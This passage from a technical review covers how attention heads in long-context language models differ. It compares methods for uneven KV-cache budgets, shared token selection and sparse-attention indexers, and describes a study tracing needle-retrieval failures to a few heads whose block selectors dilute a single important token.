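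As a shortcut, ChampionKV uses only each head's largest weight. It divides the budget in proportion to one over that weight, which is 1.33 for the peaked head and 6.67 for the flat one. After rounding, the peaked head gets one token and the flat head gets seven.

| Tokens for peaked / flat head | Coverage, peaked | Coverage, flat | Output error, peaked | Output error, flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
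| 4 / 4 (equal) | 0.96 | 0.54 | 3% | 35% |
| 2 / 6 (Ada-KV) | 0.94 | 0.78 | 4% | 8% |
| 1 / 7 (ChampionKV) | 0.75 | 0.89 | 14% | 9% |

Ada-KV's split makes the peaked head slightly worse and the flat head much better. ChampionKV's shortcut cuts the peaked head's budget too much because it doesn't account for that head's second important token. As safeguards, the full method guarantees every head a fifth of an equal share, which rounds down to zero here, and gives nothing more to heads whose largest weight is below 0.01. The largest weight may also belong to the attention sink, which can make a head look concentrated even if it spreads the rest of its attention widely.

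S-HPLB, by Liu and colleagues, reaches the same split as Ada-KV in this example by repeatedly moving tokens from the head with the highest coverage to the head with the lowest. The two rules differ when a head's weights are extremely flat. If a head has 100,000 equal weights, each token adds only 0.001% to its coverage, so Ada-KV gives the head almost no tokens, while S-HPLB keeps adding them because the head's coverage stays low. Neither rule depends on whether the head's output affects the answer.

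### Equal totals in every layer

The ChampionKV experiments hold the total budget equal more strictly than most. They start from SnapKV, which gives every head the same budget. Each head keeps the last 32 tokens of the prompt and fills the rest of its budget with the earlier tokens that those 32 attended to most. ChampionKV keeps the same total budget in each layer and the same ranking of tokens within each head, and changes only how the budget is split between heads. The table shows average scores for Llama-3.1-70B on the 16 LongBench tasks. The model scored 47.9 with the full cache.

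| Average tokens kept per head | Equal budgets (SnapKV) | ChampionKV | Ada-KV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 40.1 | 41.8 | 42.7 |
| 128 | 43.6 | 44.2 | 44.8 |
| 512 | 47.2 | 47.6 | 47.5 |
| 2,048 | 47.8 | 48.1 | 47.7 |

Uneven budgets help most when each head keeps few tokens. With 2,048 tokens per head, equal budgets already score within 0.1 points of the full cache, so there is little left to gain. Chen and colleagues report that ChampionKV's advantage over SnapKV is statistically significant on this model, although they count the same 16 tasks at four budgets as 64 separate comparisons.

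With the same total budget, ChampionKV retained more attention mass than the equal split on both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, but it gave better answers in only 39% to 44% of the comparisons. Ada-KV had the best average on these two models at seven of the eight budgets tested, so the problem may be ChampionKV's shortcut rather than uneven budgets.

### RTPurbo

RTPurbo sorts heads into two groups and also lets the budget vary with the query. Starting from a finished model, Zhou and colleagues score every query head on one long text with their repeated-passage test and keep the top 15% as retrieval heads. All other heads read only four sink tokens and the latest 8,192 tokens, in both prefill and decode.

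The retrieval heads read all tokens during prefill. During decode, each uses an indexer with two small learned matrices, which reduce the query and the keys from 128 numbers to 16 before RoPE rotates them. The dot products of these short vectors give estimated attention weights. The head selects blocks of 64 tokens, starting with the highest-scoring, until their estimated attention mass reaches 90%, and computes exact attention on them with the full keys and values. To avoid sorting thousands of blocks at every step, the software groups them into 256 bins by score and adds up the mass from the highest bin down.

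Training has two stages of about 600 steps each. The first trains only the indexers, which have 4,096 parameters per head, to reproduce each head's true attention weights. The second, called self-distillation, freezes the indexers and trains the rest of the model to match the predictions of the original model with full attention. This stage compares predictions for only about 1.2 million tokens.

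The table compares the result with RazorAttention, full attention, and a version of RTPurbo in which every retrieval head reads a fixed 4,096 tokens. All of them use Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B.

| Method | LongBench | RULER, 32K | RULER, 64K | Multi-key needles, 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 53.8 | 89.7 | 86.2 | 99.7 |
| RazorAttention | 53.0 | 88.7 | 85.1 | 98.7 |
| RTPurbo, fixed 4,096 | 53.3 | 84.4 | 70.5 | 50.7 |
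| RTPurbo, top-p | 54.2 | 90.0 | 85.5 | 98.6 |

RazorAttention uses the same share of retrieval heads, lets them read the full context and requires no training. It scores only about one point below full attention, so most heads don't need distant text on these tests. RTPurbo scores slightly higher even though its retrieval heads read far less, but some of that advantage may come from the distillation.

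Neither comparison includes equal budgets with the same total. At 64K, RazorAttention's heads read an average of about 16,800 tokens each. If every head had a sliding window of that size, none could reach a needle in the first three quarters of the text, so the uneven split is clearly better than equal windows. A harder test would compare it with equal budgets and a good method for selecting which tokens each head reads.

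The fixed budget of 4,096 tokens did badly, though it was probably no smaller than top-p's average budget. In the one layer that Zhou and colleagues profiled at 64K, top-p kept fewer than 4,096 tokens per retrieval head on average, even on multi-key needles. If that layer is typical, the fixed version read more tokens but scored 76.5 against top-p's 99.9 on single-key needles. A few heads or queries could still need tens of thousands of tokens even when the average is low. But because top-p adapts to both the head and the query, this result can't show how much of the gain comes from differences between heads.

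Local heads make up 85% of the heads in this layer and read 8,196 tokens each, while the retrieval heads averaged 3,316 on the multi-key task. Local heads therefore account for over 90% of the tokens read. A retrieval head usually has the smaller budget, but it can read tokens from anywhere in the text. Doubling the share of retrieval heads to 30% changed no score by more than 0.3 points.

On the 2024 and 2025 AIME math competitions, a related reasoning model scored 86.7% with both full attention and top-p, and 80% with the fixed budget. Each competition has 30 problems, so the gap is two problems. On MMLU-Pro, the chemistry score fell from 88.0 with full attention to 51.4 with the fixed budget, but the physics score fell only from 90.8 to 90.6. It's hard to see why a budget that is enough for physics would be so inadequate for chemistry, so something else may have gone wrong in the fixed-budget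 version.

For a single attention layer, prefill was 2.8 times as fast as full attention at 32,000 tokens and 9.4 times as fast at a million. Decode was 1.5 and 2.0 times as fast at those lengths. The speedup for a whole model would be smaller, because attention is only part of the work. The decode gain is modest for a method that skips more than 97% of query-key pairs at 512,000 tokens. There are two likely reasons. Every retrieval head still has to score all the tokens with its indexer, and query heads that share a key-value head may choose different tokens, all of which the GPU has to load.

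### Giving heads different mechanisms

Heads can also differ in how they process the context. In *LycheeDecode* (2026), Lin, Li and colleagues let a small set of retrieval heads select the important tokens, which the remaining heads then reuse. The method learns which heads belong in each group using the HardKuma probability distribution, which makes a nearly yes-or-no choice trainable. It matched full attention on long-context and reasoning tasks, with a speedup of up to 2.7 times at 128,000 tokens. This comparison shows that the division of work is good enough, but not whether it works better than treating all heads the same way with the same amount of computation.

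*HydraHead* comes closer to a fair comparison. It keeps full attention in the heads that its causal tests rank highest and converts the rest to linear attention, which needs no KV cache. The two mechanisms produce outputs of different scales, so it normalises each head's output and learns a separate scaling factor for each head. Training first matches each layer's output to that of the original model, then matches the whole model's predictions, and finally adapts the model to longer texts.

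When trained the same way, a version of Qwen3-1.7B with full attention in an eighth of its heads matched the long-context performance of a model with full attention in a quarter of its layers. Both used linear attention elsewhere. Using half as many full-attention heads may not halve the memory needed for the cache, because two query heads in Qwen3-1.7B share each key-value head. If the full-attention heads all belong to different pairs, an eighth of the query heads still need a quarter of the cache.

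In the experiments by Shi, Yin and Li, mixing the two mechanisms within layers scored no better than alternating whole layers. They trained their models from scratch, so retrieval heads could form wherever full attention was available. *HydraHead* converts an existing model, whose retrieval heads are already scattered among other heads, so choosing between whole layers can't separate the two kinds. This difference would explain both results, but it also means *HydraHead*'s gain may be better evidence about how to convert existing models than about how to design new ones.

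### One ranking for all heads

ProxyAttn and LessIsMore instead use the same ranking of tokens for many heads. ProxyAttn still gives each head its own budget, which is the share of blocks the head needs to cover 90% or 95% of its attention. It estimates this budget during prefill from the last block of queries. The head then reads that share of blocks from the top of the common ranking.

With the 95% target, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 90.2 on RULER while skipping 69% of the attention computation, compared with 89.5 for full attention. With the 90% target, it skipped 80% and scored 89.4. At 128,000 tokens, prefill was up to 2.4 times as fast with little loss of accuracy. Llama-3.1-70B lost more accuracy at that length, scoring 62.2 against 65.0 for full attention, and was about twice as fast.

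Wang and colleagues also replaced the separate budgets with one fixed budget for all heads and compared the two versions at increasing levels of skipped computation. Separate budgets were clearly better at the same level, and accuracy dropped noticeably only when more than 90% of the computation was skipped. Both versions used the same ranking method, so this is direct evidence that fitting the budget to each head improves accuracy for the same amount of computation.

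LessIsMore gives every head the same budget. The first two layers use full attention. In one later layer, the method takes each head's highest-scoring tokens and merges them into a single set, which all heads in the following layers reuse. A quarter of the budget goes to the most recent tokens. Yang and colleagues compared LessIsMore with TidalDecode, which selects the same number of tokens in the same layer, but separately for each head. The table shows accuracy on the 2024 AIME with Qwen3-8B, which scored 74.5% with full attention.

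| Tokens per head | Separate sets (TidalDecode) | Shared set (LessIsMore) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 53.3% | 73.8% |
| 4,000 | 70.0% | 75.8% |
| 6,000 | 71.3% | 76.7% |

The model's solutions were also shorter with the shared set than with TidalDecode. With 2,000 tokens per head, they averaged 15,800 tokens, compared with 17,400 for TidalDecode and 14,800 for full attention, so selection errors make generation slower as well as less accurate.

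This is a large advantage for treating heads alike, but it depends on reusing the selection across layers. The tokens that a head attends to most in layer 12 are a poor guide to which tokens matter for the head with the same number in layer 20, since the two heads have no particular connection. Tokens that receive high attention from many heads are a safer choice. When Yang and colleagues made a new selection in every layer, selecting tokens separately for each head retained a competitive share of the attention mass. The reserved recent tokens also contribute. On one AIME problem, merging the heads' selections without reserving recent tokens retained more attention mass than TidalDecode but still led to a wrong answer, while adding the recent tokens led to the right one.

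Methods that read the same number of tokens per head can also differ in memory traffic. With 2,000 tokens per head in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the GPU loaded 2.34 MB when heads had separate sets of tokens and 1.04 MB when they shared one. The shared set needs less traffic because four query heads share a key-value head, so once a token is loaded for one of them, the other three can read it with almost no extra memory traffic. Giving a peaked head more tokens than it needs is therefore less wasteful than it appears from the token count.

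Heads can share a ranking of tokens and still have separate budgets, because a budget only sets how far down the ranking a head reads. In the eight-token example, a single ranking that starts with tokens 2, 5, 1, 3, 4 and 6 suits both heads. The peaked head reads the first two and the flat head reads all six, which is the split Ada-KV makes. A single ranking also suits any other two heads whose scores differ only in spread. When heads need different tokens, a shared ranking makes them read more tokens, because each head has to read far enough down the list to reach the ones it needs.

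### Processors that wait for the slowest head

Uneven budgets can save computation without saving time. Serving systems often divide a layer's heads between several GPUs, and the next step can't start until every GPU has finished. Suppose four heads need 8,000, 7,000, 2,000 and 1,000 tokens. If the first two are on one GPU and the last two on another, the first GPU reads 15,000 tokens while the second reads 3,000 and then waits.

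S-HPLB sorts the heads from largest budget to smallest and assigns each one to the GPU with the least work so far. In this case both GPUs end up with 9,000 tokens, so the layer takes about 40% less time. In Liu and colleagues' measurements on Llama-3.1-8B, balancing the heads this way made attention up to 1.26 times as fast. The assignment relies on budgets set in advance, so a top-p rule that changes the budgets with every query could make the GPUs' workloads unequal again.

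S-HPLB averaged 75.9 on RULER with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 70.5 for MInference, whose sparse patterns it builds on, and 76.4 for full attention. Each method used the settings from its own paper, so these scores don't isolate the effect of moving budgets between heads. Liu and colleagues also varied every method's settings on one multi-key needle task and plotted accuracy against time. S-HPLB generally gave a better trade-off between the two in both models they tested.

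During decode, the difficulty is in memory management. To save time, serving software records a sequence of GPU operations once and replays it at every step, which requires a fixed memory layout. Heads that keep different and changing numbers of tokens break that layout. Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *HARD-KV*, measured the cost with Qwen3-8B on the 2024 AIME:

| Setup | Tokens generated per second |
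|---|---|
| No compression | 346 |
| No compression, recorded operations | 477 |
| Same fixed budget for every head | 806 |
| Top-p budgets without a fixed layout | 279–301 |
| Top-p budgets with HARD-KV | 632–732 |

Without special handling, uneven budgets made generation slower than no compression. HARD-KV leaves recent tokens untouched and, every 128 steps, selects which older tokens each head keeps. At first it only marks the selected tokens and skips the others. When a head's cache exceeds a limit, HARD-KV copies the selected tokens into one continuous region with a regular layout. Copying takes time, but it can halve later attention time for sequences longer than about 10,000 tokens. HARD-KV recovers most of the lost speed, though an equal fixed budget is still faster.

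The accuracy comparisons hold resource use roughly equal, because HARD-KV treats the fixed budget as an upper limit for each head. Across three mathematics tests, three ways of ranking tokens and three budgets, HARD-KV was more accurate than equal budgets in 21 of 27 comparisons. The effect varied greatly. With SnapKV's ranking and a limit of 4,096 tokens, accuracy rose from 27.9% to 42.3% on the 2025 AIME but fell from 57.7% to 56.7% on the 2024 AIME. HARD-KV's best result on the 2024 AIME in these comparisons was 57.9%, far below the 79.9% achieved with full attention.

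### What accuracy gains reveal about heads

When uneven budgets beat equal ones with the same total budget, the simplest explanation is that some heads can work with fewer tokens than others. This doesn't show that the heads with large budgets retrieve facts or have any other particular function, because most of these rules are based only on how the attention weights are distributed. A useful control would keep the same set of budgets but shuffle them among the heads of each layer. If accuracy stayed the same, it wouldn't matter which head in a layer gets which budget.

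RTPurbo's results are harder to interpret because its second stage retrains the whole model after most heads have lost access to distant text, so other heads may learn to do what the restricted heads used to do. RazorAttention's small loss is better evidence about the original heads because the method leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Still, that result shows only that the tests rarely depended on what the restricted heads read more than a few thousand tokens back.

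Good accuracy with a shared set of tokens is just as ambiguous. In LessIsMore, all heads read the same tokens, but each still computes its own weights and output. One head could use an earlier equation to find a number while another uses it to check a sign. Good accuracy therefore shows that the shared set contains enough of what the heads need, but not that they use it in the same way.

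## Sparse attention in trained and released models

Most of the methods so far add a selector to a model trained with full attention. Several developers now release models with a selector built in, and many of them train the model and selector together, so the heads can adapt to the selector. The selector's design determines how much heads in the same layer can differ in the tokens they read.

### One list per layer, per group or per head

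DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA), which the Chinese company DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), allows the least variation. In each layer, a small trained indexer gives every earlier token s a score for the current token t:

I(t, s) = Σⱼ wⱼ · max(0, qⱼ · kₛ)

The sum runs over the indexer's own heads, which are separate from the layer's attention heads. Each indexer head has a query qⱼ and a weight wⱼ computed from the current token, and all of them compare their queries with the same indexer key kₛ. Every attention head in the layer then reads the same 2,048 highest-scoring tokens. The attention heads also share one stored entry per token, so selecting the same tokens for all of them keeps memory traffic low. According to *ADIndex* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), GLM-5.1 also uses DSA.

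*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives each key-value head its own list. Its 109-billion-parameter model has 64 query heads and four key-value heads per layer, so 16 query heads share each list. MoBA (Mixture of Block Attention) makes a separate list for every query head. The table also includes InfLLM-V2, as used in the open model MiniCPM4.1-8B, and SeerAttention-R, which adds trained gates to a finished model and selects blocks only during decoding.

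| Design | Heads that share a list | What the list contains | Basis of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA | All heads in a layer | 2,048 tokens | Trained indexer, token by token |
| MiniMax Sparse Attention | Query heads of one key-value head | 16 blocks of 128 tokens | Highest token score in the block, from a trained indexer |
| InfLLM-V2 | Query heads of one key-value head | 96 blocks of 64 tokens | Average keys of 32-token windows |
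| SeerAttention-R | Query heads of one key-value head | Blocks | Trained gate |
| MoBA | None | Very large blocks | Average key of the block |

Native Sparse Attention (NSA) also selects blocks, and adds a sliding window and a compressed view of the whole context.

Heads that share a list of tokens can still weight those tokens differently. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps one list per layer, but each head also has a learned softmax term like the one in gpt-oss, which lets it give almost no weight to the listed tokens if none are relevant to it.

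Heads read different tokens when the design allows it. Lai and colleagues mapped the selections of four groups of heads in two layers. All the groups chose the attention sink and the recent text, but they visibly differed in their choices further back. These differences don't establish that the model needs separate lists. After long-context training, Lai and colleagues' model scored 72.1 on RULER at 128,000 tokens, against 72.0 for full attention. DeepSeek-V3.2, with one list per layer, also performed about as well as its predecessor with full attention. Neither report compares different ways of sharing lists within one model.

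### Training an indexer on all heads at once

Choosing the top 2,048 tokens is an all-or-nothing decision, so the usual training objective provides no gradient for the indexer. To give the indexer a separate target, DeepSeek sums the attention weights of all heads in the layer for each query and divides by their total. The training loss is the KL divergence between this distribution and a softmax over the indexer's scores. During a 1,000-step warm-up, only the indexer trains, while the rest of the model is frozen and uses full attention. The whole model then trains for 15,000 steps, attending only to the selected tokens.

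The sum across heads doesn't record which head attended to which token. A layer whose ten heads each give all their attention to a different token produces the same target as a layer whose ten heads all spread theirs evenly over the same ten tokens. An indexer trained on the sum can't distinguish the two layers, even though each head needs one token in the first and ten in the second.

The sum still protects heads that depend on a single token. In a layer with 100 heads, a token that gets 5% of one head's attention has at least 0.05% of the combined total. At most 2,000 tokens can have that large a share, so a perfect indexer that selects 2,048 tokens must include them all. Heads that spread their attention widely are at risk. If a head attends evenly to 5,000 tokens, each token gets only 0.0002% of the combined total from that head, and tokens that get more attention from other heads can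 easily displace it.

A real indexer makes errors, and training only weakly penalises an error that affects one head. Suppose one head in 100 gives 90% of its attention to a certain token, and the indexer scores that token as average among 100,000. The training loss rises by about 0.05. If all 100 heads gave the token 90%, the same error would raise the loss by about 10. After the warm-up, DeepSeek computes this loss only over the selected tokens, so leaving a token out no longer directly increases the loss.

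The attention sink can also dominate the target. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) therefore removes the sink and the most recent tokens from the sum before rescaling it. This changes how much each head counts, because a head that gives 95% of its attention to those tokens contributes only the other 5%. That seems sensible if the head is mostly idle, but it also reduces the influence of a head that attends to one useful distant token while giving much of its attention to the sink.

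Lai and colleagues found that letting the gradient of the indexer's loss reach the main model's parameters could damage the model, with scores on short tasks gradually falling. Their explanation is that the model can reduce the loss by simplifying its own attention, which makes the indexer's task easier without improving the indexer. They block this gradient, as DeepSeek does. Otherwise, training could remove some of the differences between heads that the indexer is supposed to handle.

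Averaging results over heads can also hide differences between them. *LatentIndex* (2026) measures how much attention mass the shared list captures for each head, relative to the best list of the same size for that head, then averages over heads. On DeepSeek-V3.2 at 128,000 tokens, its selector improves this average by 3.28 percentage points over an earlier method. As with the averages for hashing methods, this figure doesn't show how the improvement is distributed across heads.

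### Sharing lists between layers

The indexer still has to score every earlier token, and Qi and colleagues found that this took 54% of GPU time during prefill at 128,000 tokens. *IndexCache* (Bai, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reduces this work by letting several layers use the same list of selected tokens. In a 30-billion-parameter model with DSA, neighbouring layers already shared 70% to 100% of their selected tokens. Removing three quarters of the indexer computations made prefill at 200,000 tokens up to 1.82 times as fast and hardly affected accuracy.

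Bai and colleagues also train an indexer on all the layers it serves. They prove that averaging its losses over the layers gives the same gradient as training it on the layers' average attention, because the part of the loss that depends on the indexer, −Σ p log q, is linear in the target p. The same algebra applies to heads, so averaging separate losses for each head would not recover the information lost by summing the heads' attention.

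They call the result a "consensus top-k", but a token can rank high without getting much attention from most heads. Among 100 heads, a token that gets 90% of one head's attention outranks a token that gets 1% from each of 50 heads.

When more layers share one selection of tokens, a token that matters to only one head is less sure to be included. With 100 heads per layer, four layers and 2,048 places, a token is guaranteed a place only if it gets about 20% of some head's attention. With 32 layers, even a token that gets all of one head's attention has no guarantee. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) reports measurements on DeepSeek-V3.2 that fit this pattern. With a quarter of the indexers, trained for the layers they serve, scores on three long-context benchmarks showed no statistically clear change. With one in 32, RULER fell by 6.4 points and LongBench-v2 by 5.2. Without the extra training, LongBench-v2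 fell by 29.8 points. Another likely cause of these drops is that an early layer can't predict which tokens much later layers will use.

*You Only Index Once* (2026) uses a single indexer for all decoder layers, but *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) argues that sharing one selection across the whole network limits performance. In that model, some layers reuse an earlier layer's list of selected tokens, while others reuse the stored keys but rescore them with their own indexer query.

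### An oracle for block selection

The work on indexers concerns whether a shared list can serve many heads. Zhang and Chen instead looked for individual heads for which a selector fails. They mainly studied the family of models that use InfLLM-V2, including MiniCPM4.1-8B. These models have 32 layers with two key-value heads each, for a total of 64, and 16 query heads share each key-value head. A key-value head reads 96 blocks for each query. Of these, 34 always cover the start of the text and the recent tokens, and the selector chooses the other 62.

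On the hardest multi-key needle task at 64,000 tokens, MiniCPM4.1-8B scored 54.1% with its selector and 97.1% with full attention. Either 62 blocks were too few or the selector chose the wrong ones. To find out which, Zhang and Chen used an oracle that computes each block's true attention mass, sums it over the 16 query heads, and selects the 62 blocks with the highest totals.

| Method | InfLLM-V2-8B, 32K | MiniCPM4.1-8B, 64K |
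|---|---|---|
| Released selector | 63.1 | 54.1 |
| Oracle for generated tokens | 85.4 | 80.0 |
| Oracle for the question and generated tokens | 95.3 | 97.5 |
| Full attention in three key-value heads | 96.0 | 97.5 |
| Full attention in the other 61 | 65.2 | 61.8 |
| Full attention in all 64 | 97.8 | 97.1 |

The oracle recovered nearly all of the loss without reading more blocks, so the loss came mostly from poor ranking rather than too small a budget. Much of it arose while the model was reading the question, before it generated anything. The budget did limit scores on inputs longer than a model was trained for. At 64,000 tokens, twice its native length, InfLLM-V2-8B scored 69.0 with the oracle and 82.5 with full attention.

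### Finding the three heads

Three key-value heads account for almost all of the loss in the table. Zhang and Chen found them by feeding the model the correct answer token by token and measuring two quantities in every key-value head.

The first, forfeited attention, is the attention to the needle that a head loses because of its selector. Suppose the oracle keeps the needle's block 90% of the time and the selector keeps it 20% of the time. If the head gives that block 30% of its attention, the forfeited attention is (0.9 − 0.2) × 0.3 = 0.21. Forfeited attention is zero if the head gives the needle's block no attention or if the selector keeps the block as often as the oracle does.

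The other quantity, the fix gain, measures the effect on the answer. Each head gets a dial α that blends its output under the selector with its output under full attention:

o(α) = o_selector + α(o_full − o_selector)

Zhang and Chen raise all the dials together from 0 to 1. At 16 points, they measure how strongly the log-probability of the answer changes with each head's dial, and they average the results. If they measured only at α = 0, they would misjudge a head that becomes useful only after others have improved.

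Fix gains ignore the sign of each head's effect on a prompt. In a simpler version of the measure, one of the three heads had the second-largest effect of all 64, but it ranked last when positive and negative effects could cancel. A large fix gain therefore shows that the answer is sensitive to which tokens are selected for a head, but not that full attention in that head always helps. The accuracy tests in the table are needed to show that benefit.

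Both measures picked out the first key-value head in layers 9, 16 and 22. Zhang and Chen checked this without the probe by giving full attention to one key-value head of InfLLM-V2-8B at a time. Accuracy rose by 15.5, 23.0 and 17.0 points for these three heads, and by at most 2.0 for any other. The three gains add up to 55.5 points, but accuracy could rise by only about 35 in total, so for many prompts full attention in any one of several heads must be enough to get the right answer. Heads can compensate for each other in a similar way in ablation experiments.

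Three of 64 key-value heads correspond to 48 of the model's 1,024 query heads. In layers 9 and 16, only a few of the 16 query heads in each group gave the needle much attention, so fewer than 48 may depend on it.

### How averaging loses a needle

Zhang and Chen explain the failure with a model of two blocks of 64 tokens. In one block, a needle token has a scaled score Δ above its 63 neighbours, which all score the same. In the competing block, every token scores δ above those neighbours. The attention masses of the two blocks are proportional to

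needle block: 63 + e^Δ

competing block: 64 e^δ

With δ = 0.5, the competing block's mass is 105.5, so the needle block has more mass if Δ is above 3.75. Zhang and Chen also give a simpler condition that is always sufficient, Δ > δ + ln 64, which here means Δ above about 4.7.

InfLLM-V2 scores the average key of each 32-token window. Averaging reduces the needle's lead to Δ/32 but leaves the competing block's lead at 0.5, so the competing block ranks higher whenever Δ is below 16. Ranking blocks by exact attention mass keeps a needle with a lead between about 4.7 and 16, but averaging loses it.

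One such competitor would do no harm, since the selector has 62 places. But a context of 64,000 tokens contains about 1,000 blocks, and in the hardest multi-key task they all consist of look-alikes. Measurements in InfLLM-V2-8B show how much the needle's neighbours matter:

| First key-value head in layer | Needle's median lead over its neighbours | Neighbours' median score relative to a typical window | Selector keeps the needle's block |
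|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 21.4 | −0.6 | 19% |
| 16 | 21.6 | −0.1 | 24% |
| 22 | 28.2 | 3.8 | 73% |
| 26 | 18.4 | 11.7 | 98% |

Judging by these medians, the needle's huge lead in layer 9 raises its window's average to only about 0.07 above that of a typical window. In layer 26, the selector succeeds mainly because the head also responds to the surrounding text. The tokens around the needle score so well that the block would rank high even without it.

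Dilution accounts for most of the misses in the three heads. The rest occur because the query heads in the group share one list of selected blocks, and the other heads score a competing block higher.

Zhang and Chen tested the explanation with a selector that scores every token separately but stores each coordinate of its key in only four bits. Using this selector in just the three heads, with the usual number of blocks, raised MiniCPM4.1-8B's accuracy at 64,000 tokens to 97.5%. Rough keys for individual tokens therefore worked well enough where exact averages of 32 keys had not.

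### Why retrieval scores pick other heads

The retrieval score of Wu and colleagues, measured with full attention, ranks different heads first. In InfLLM-V2-8B, the three heads with the highest scores were in layers 22, 26 and 29. Giving those heads the four-bit selector raised accuracy from 65.5% to 81.0%, whereas giving it to the heads in layers 9, 16 and 22 raised accuracy to 98.0%. Choosing heads by their attention to the needle did no better than the retrieval score, at 80.5%.

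Heads that attend strongly to the needle score high in both rankings, but the selector already finds the needle for many of them. The layer-26 head may be important for retrieval, yet a better selector would barely help it. To predict the damage, we need to know both how much the model depends on a head and how poorly the selector chooses tokens for that head.

Which heads the probe flags also depends on the calibration text. With one needle among repeated filler sentences, the probe flagged no heads, because no competing block resembled the needle. With essays as background, it flagged the layer-9 head but missed those in layers 16 and 22.

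### Other models and selectors

For other selectors, Zhang and Chen gave full attention to the heads with the largest fix gains, adding heads until they had closed 90% of the gap on calibration prompts. The table shows accuracy on separate test prompts.

| Model and selector | Heads flagged | Released selector | Full attention in flagged heads | In as many random heads | In all heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
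| Qwen3-8B, SeerAttention-R | 18 of 288 | 29.8 | 97.7 | 31.4 | 98.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, SeerAttention-R | 5 of 320 | 54.5 | 96.9 | 54.6 | 99.7 |
| NSA-8B, NSA | 4 of 64 | 14.1 | 95.2 | 13.5 | 98.1 |
| Dash-8B, DashAttention | 13 of 64 | 66.6 | 98.0 | 91.0 | 99.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, MoBA | 513 of 1,152 | 21.1 | 89.6 | 50.5 | 94.4 |

Head counts refer to query heads in the MoBA row and key-value heads in the other rows. The MoBA row uses a single-needle task because the MoBA models could barely do the multi-key task even with full attention. On Dash-8B, random heads did almost as well as flagged ones, partly because a random set of 13 often includes one of the three important heads.

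The number of heads flagged for MoBA depends heavily on the cutoff. It falls from 513 to 323 if the heads only have to close 80% of the gap. With so many heads, the choice of test makes little difference. A set of 513 chosen with RazorAttention's test for retrieval heads scored 85.9, close to the probe's 89.6.

The heads flagged on synthetic needles also helped Qwen3-8B on a more realistic task, finding one of several similar passages in a long conversation. The model scored 29.2 with SeerAttention-R, 33.2 when the 18 flagged heads used full attention, and 36.0 when all heads did. Using full attention in random heads instead gave 29.3. On Qwen3-14B, where the selector caused a smaller loss, full attention in the flagged heads made no difference.

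### What the repair costs

Using full attention in three heads adds little computing time. With it, InfLLM-V2-8B still kept 84% to 89% of the time sparse attention saves before the first generated token. But it lowered accuracy on some other tasks, as these results at 32,000 tokens show. PopQA consists of factual questions with retrieved passages.

| Change to InfLLM-V2-8B | Multi-key needles | Common-word extraction | PopQA |
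|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1 | 45.5 | 41.2 |
| Full attention in three heads | 96.0 | 33.9 | 38.0 |
| Four-bit selector in three heads, generated tokens only | 85.6 | 45.6 | 41.0 |
| Four-bit selector in 16 heads, question and generated tokens | 94.2 | 52.7 | 37.2 |
| Full attention in all heads | 97.8 | 51.6 | 39.5 |

Combining full attention in three heads with sparse attention in the other 61 causes the harm. Zhang and Chen suggest that a head's original selection may already be the better summary when an answer depends on many tokens, but this can't fully explain the harm, because full attention in every head gives a better word-extraction score than the original selector.

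The heads that matter for word extraction mostly differ from those found with needle tests. Zhang and Chen chose the 16 heads in the table by how much attention each head lost on word-extraction prompts, and only three of them had already been found. A repair based on needle tests would miss the other 13.

The side effects also vary between models. On MiniCPM4.1-8B at 64,000 tokens, using full attention in the three heads barely changed the word extraction score (11.8 to 11.6) but lowered accuracy at tracing chains of variable assignments from 74.4 to 60.9. Full attention in all heads scored 46.9 on the tracing task, so sparse selection was improving the model's accuracy on it.

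### Selectors that score single tokens

Zhang and Chen found no multi-key loss in two models that select individual tokens. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 100% at 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. When the same model read every token, it scored 100% at the first two lengths and 98% at the third. LongCat-Flash-Lite-Sparse stayed within 0.1 points of full attention at the two lengths they tested, even though its selector shares each list of selected tokens across a group of layers (*LongCat Sparse Attention*, 2026).

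A needle can't be diluted, because its key isn't averaged with neighbouring keys. The combined training target also favours needles, since a token that gets a large share of any one head's attention ranks high in the sum. But scores this close to 100% leave little room to detect differences, and a multi-key needle is the easy case for a shared list. A shared list is more likely to harm diffuse heads, and Zhang and Chen didn't test these two models on word extraction.

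Block selection can also avoid diluting needles. MiniMax Sparse Attention scores each block by its highest-scoring token, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash does the same when it narrows the candidates for later layers. In the two-block example, this rule ranks the needle block higher whenever Δ is above 0.5.

It makes the opposite mistake when attention is flat. If Δ is 1, the competing block has 1.6 times the attention mass of the needle block, but the needle block still ranks first. Lai and colleagues' results at 128,000 tokens are in the expected direction. Compared with full attention, their model scored 2.2 points higher on the harder needle tasks and 1.4 points lower on word extraction. The differences are small, and the two models were trained separately, so other causes are possible.

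### Separating heads from selectors

The heads in layers 9, 16 and 22 ranked first under InfLLM-V2, NSA and DashAttention, so their difficulty isn't specific to one selector. They need a single token whose neighbours look unimportant. However, all these models descend from MiniCPM4-8B and may have inherited the same three heads, so these results are closer to one example than to several independent ones.

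Two selectors were tested on models derived from Qwen3-8B. Under SeerAttention-R, 18 key-value heads were flagged, which together serve 72 query heads, about 6% of the total. Under MoBA, 45% of the query heads were flagged. The tasks differed and the MoBA model had extra training, but the gap is so large that the number of failing heads is probably not a fixed property of Qwen3-8B.

MoBA lets its heads differ the most in which tokens they read, yet its loss was spread over the most heads. In DSA, all heads read the same tokens, and it showed no loss on needle tests. Giving each head its own list of tokens helps little if the selector can't find the tokens that head needs.
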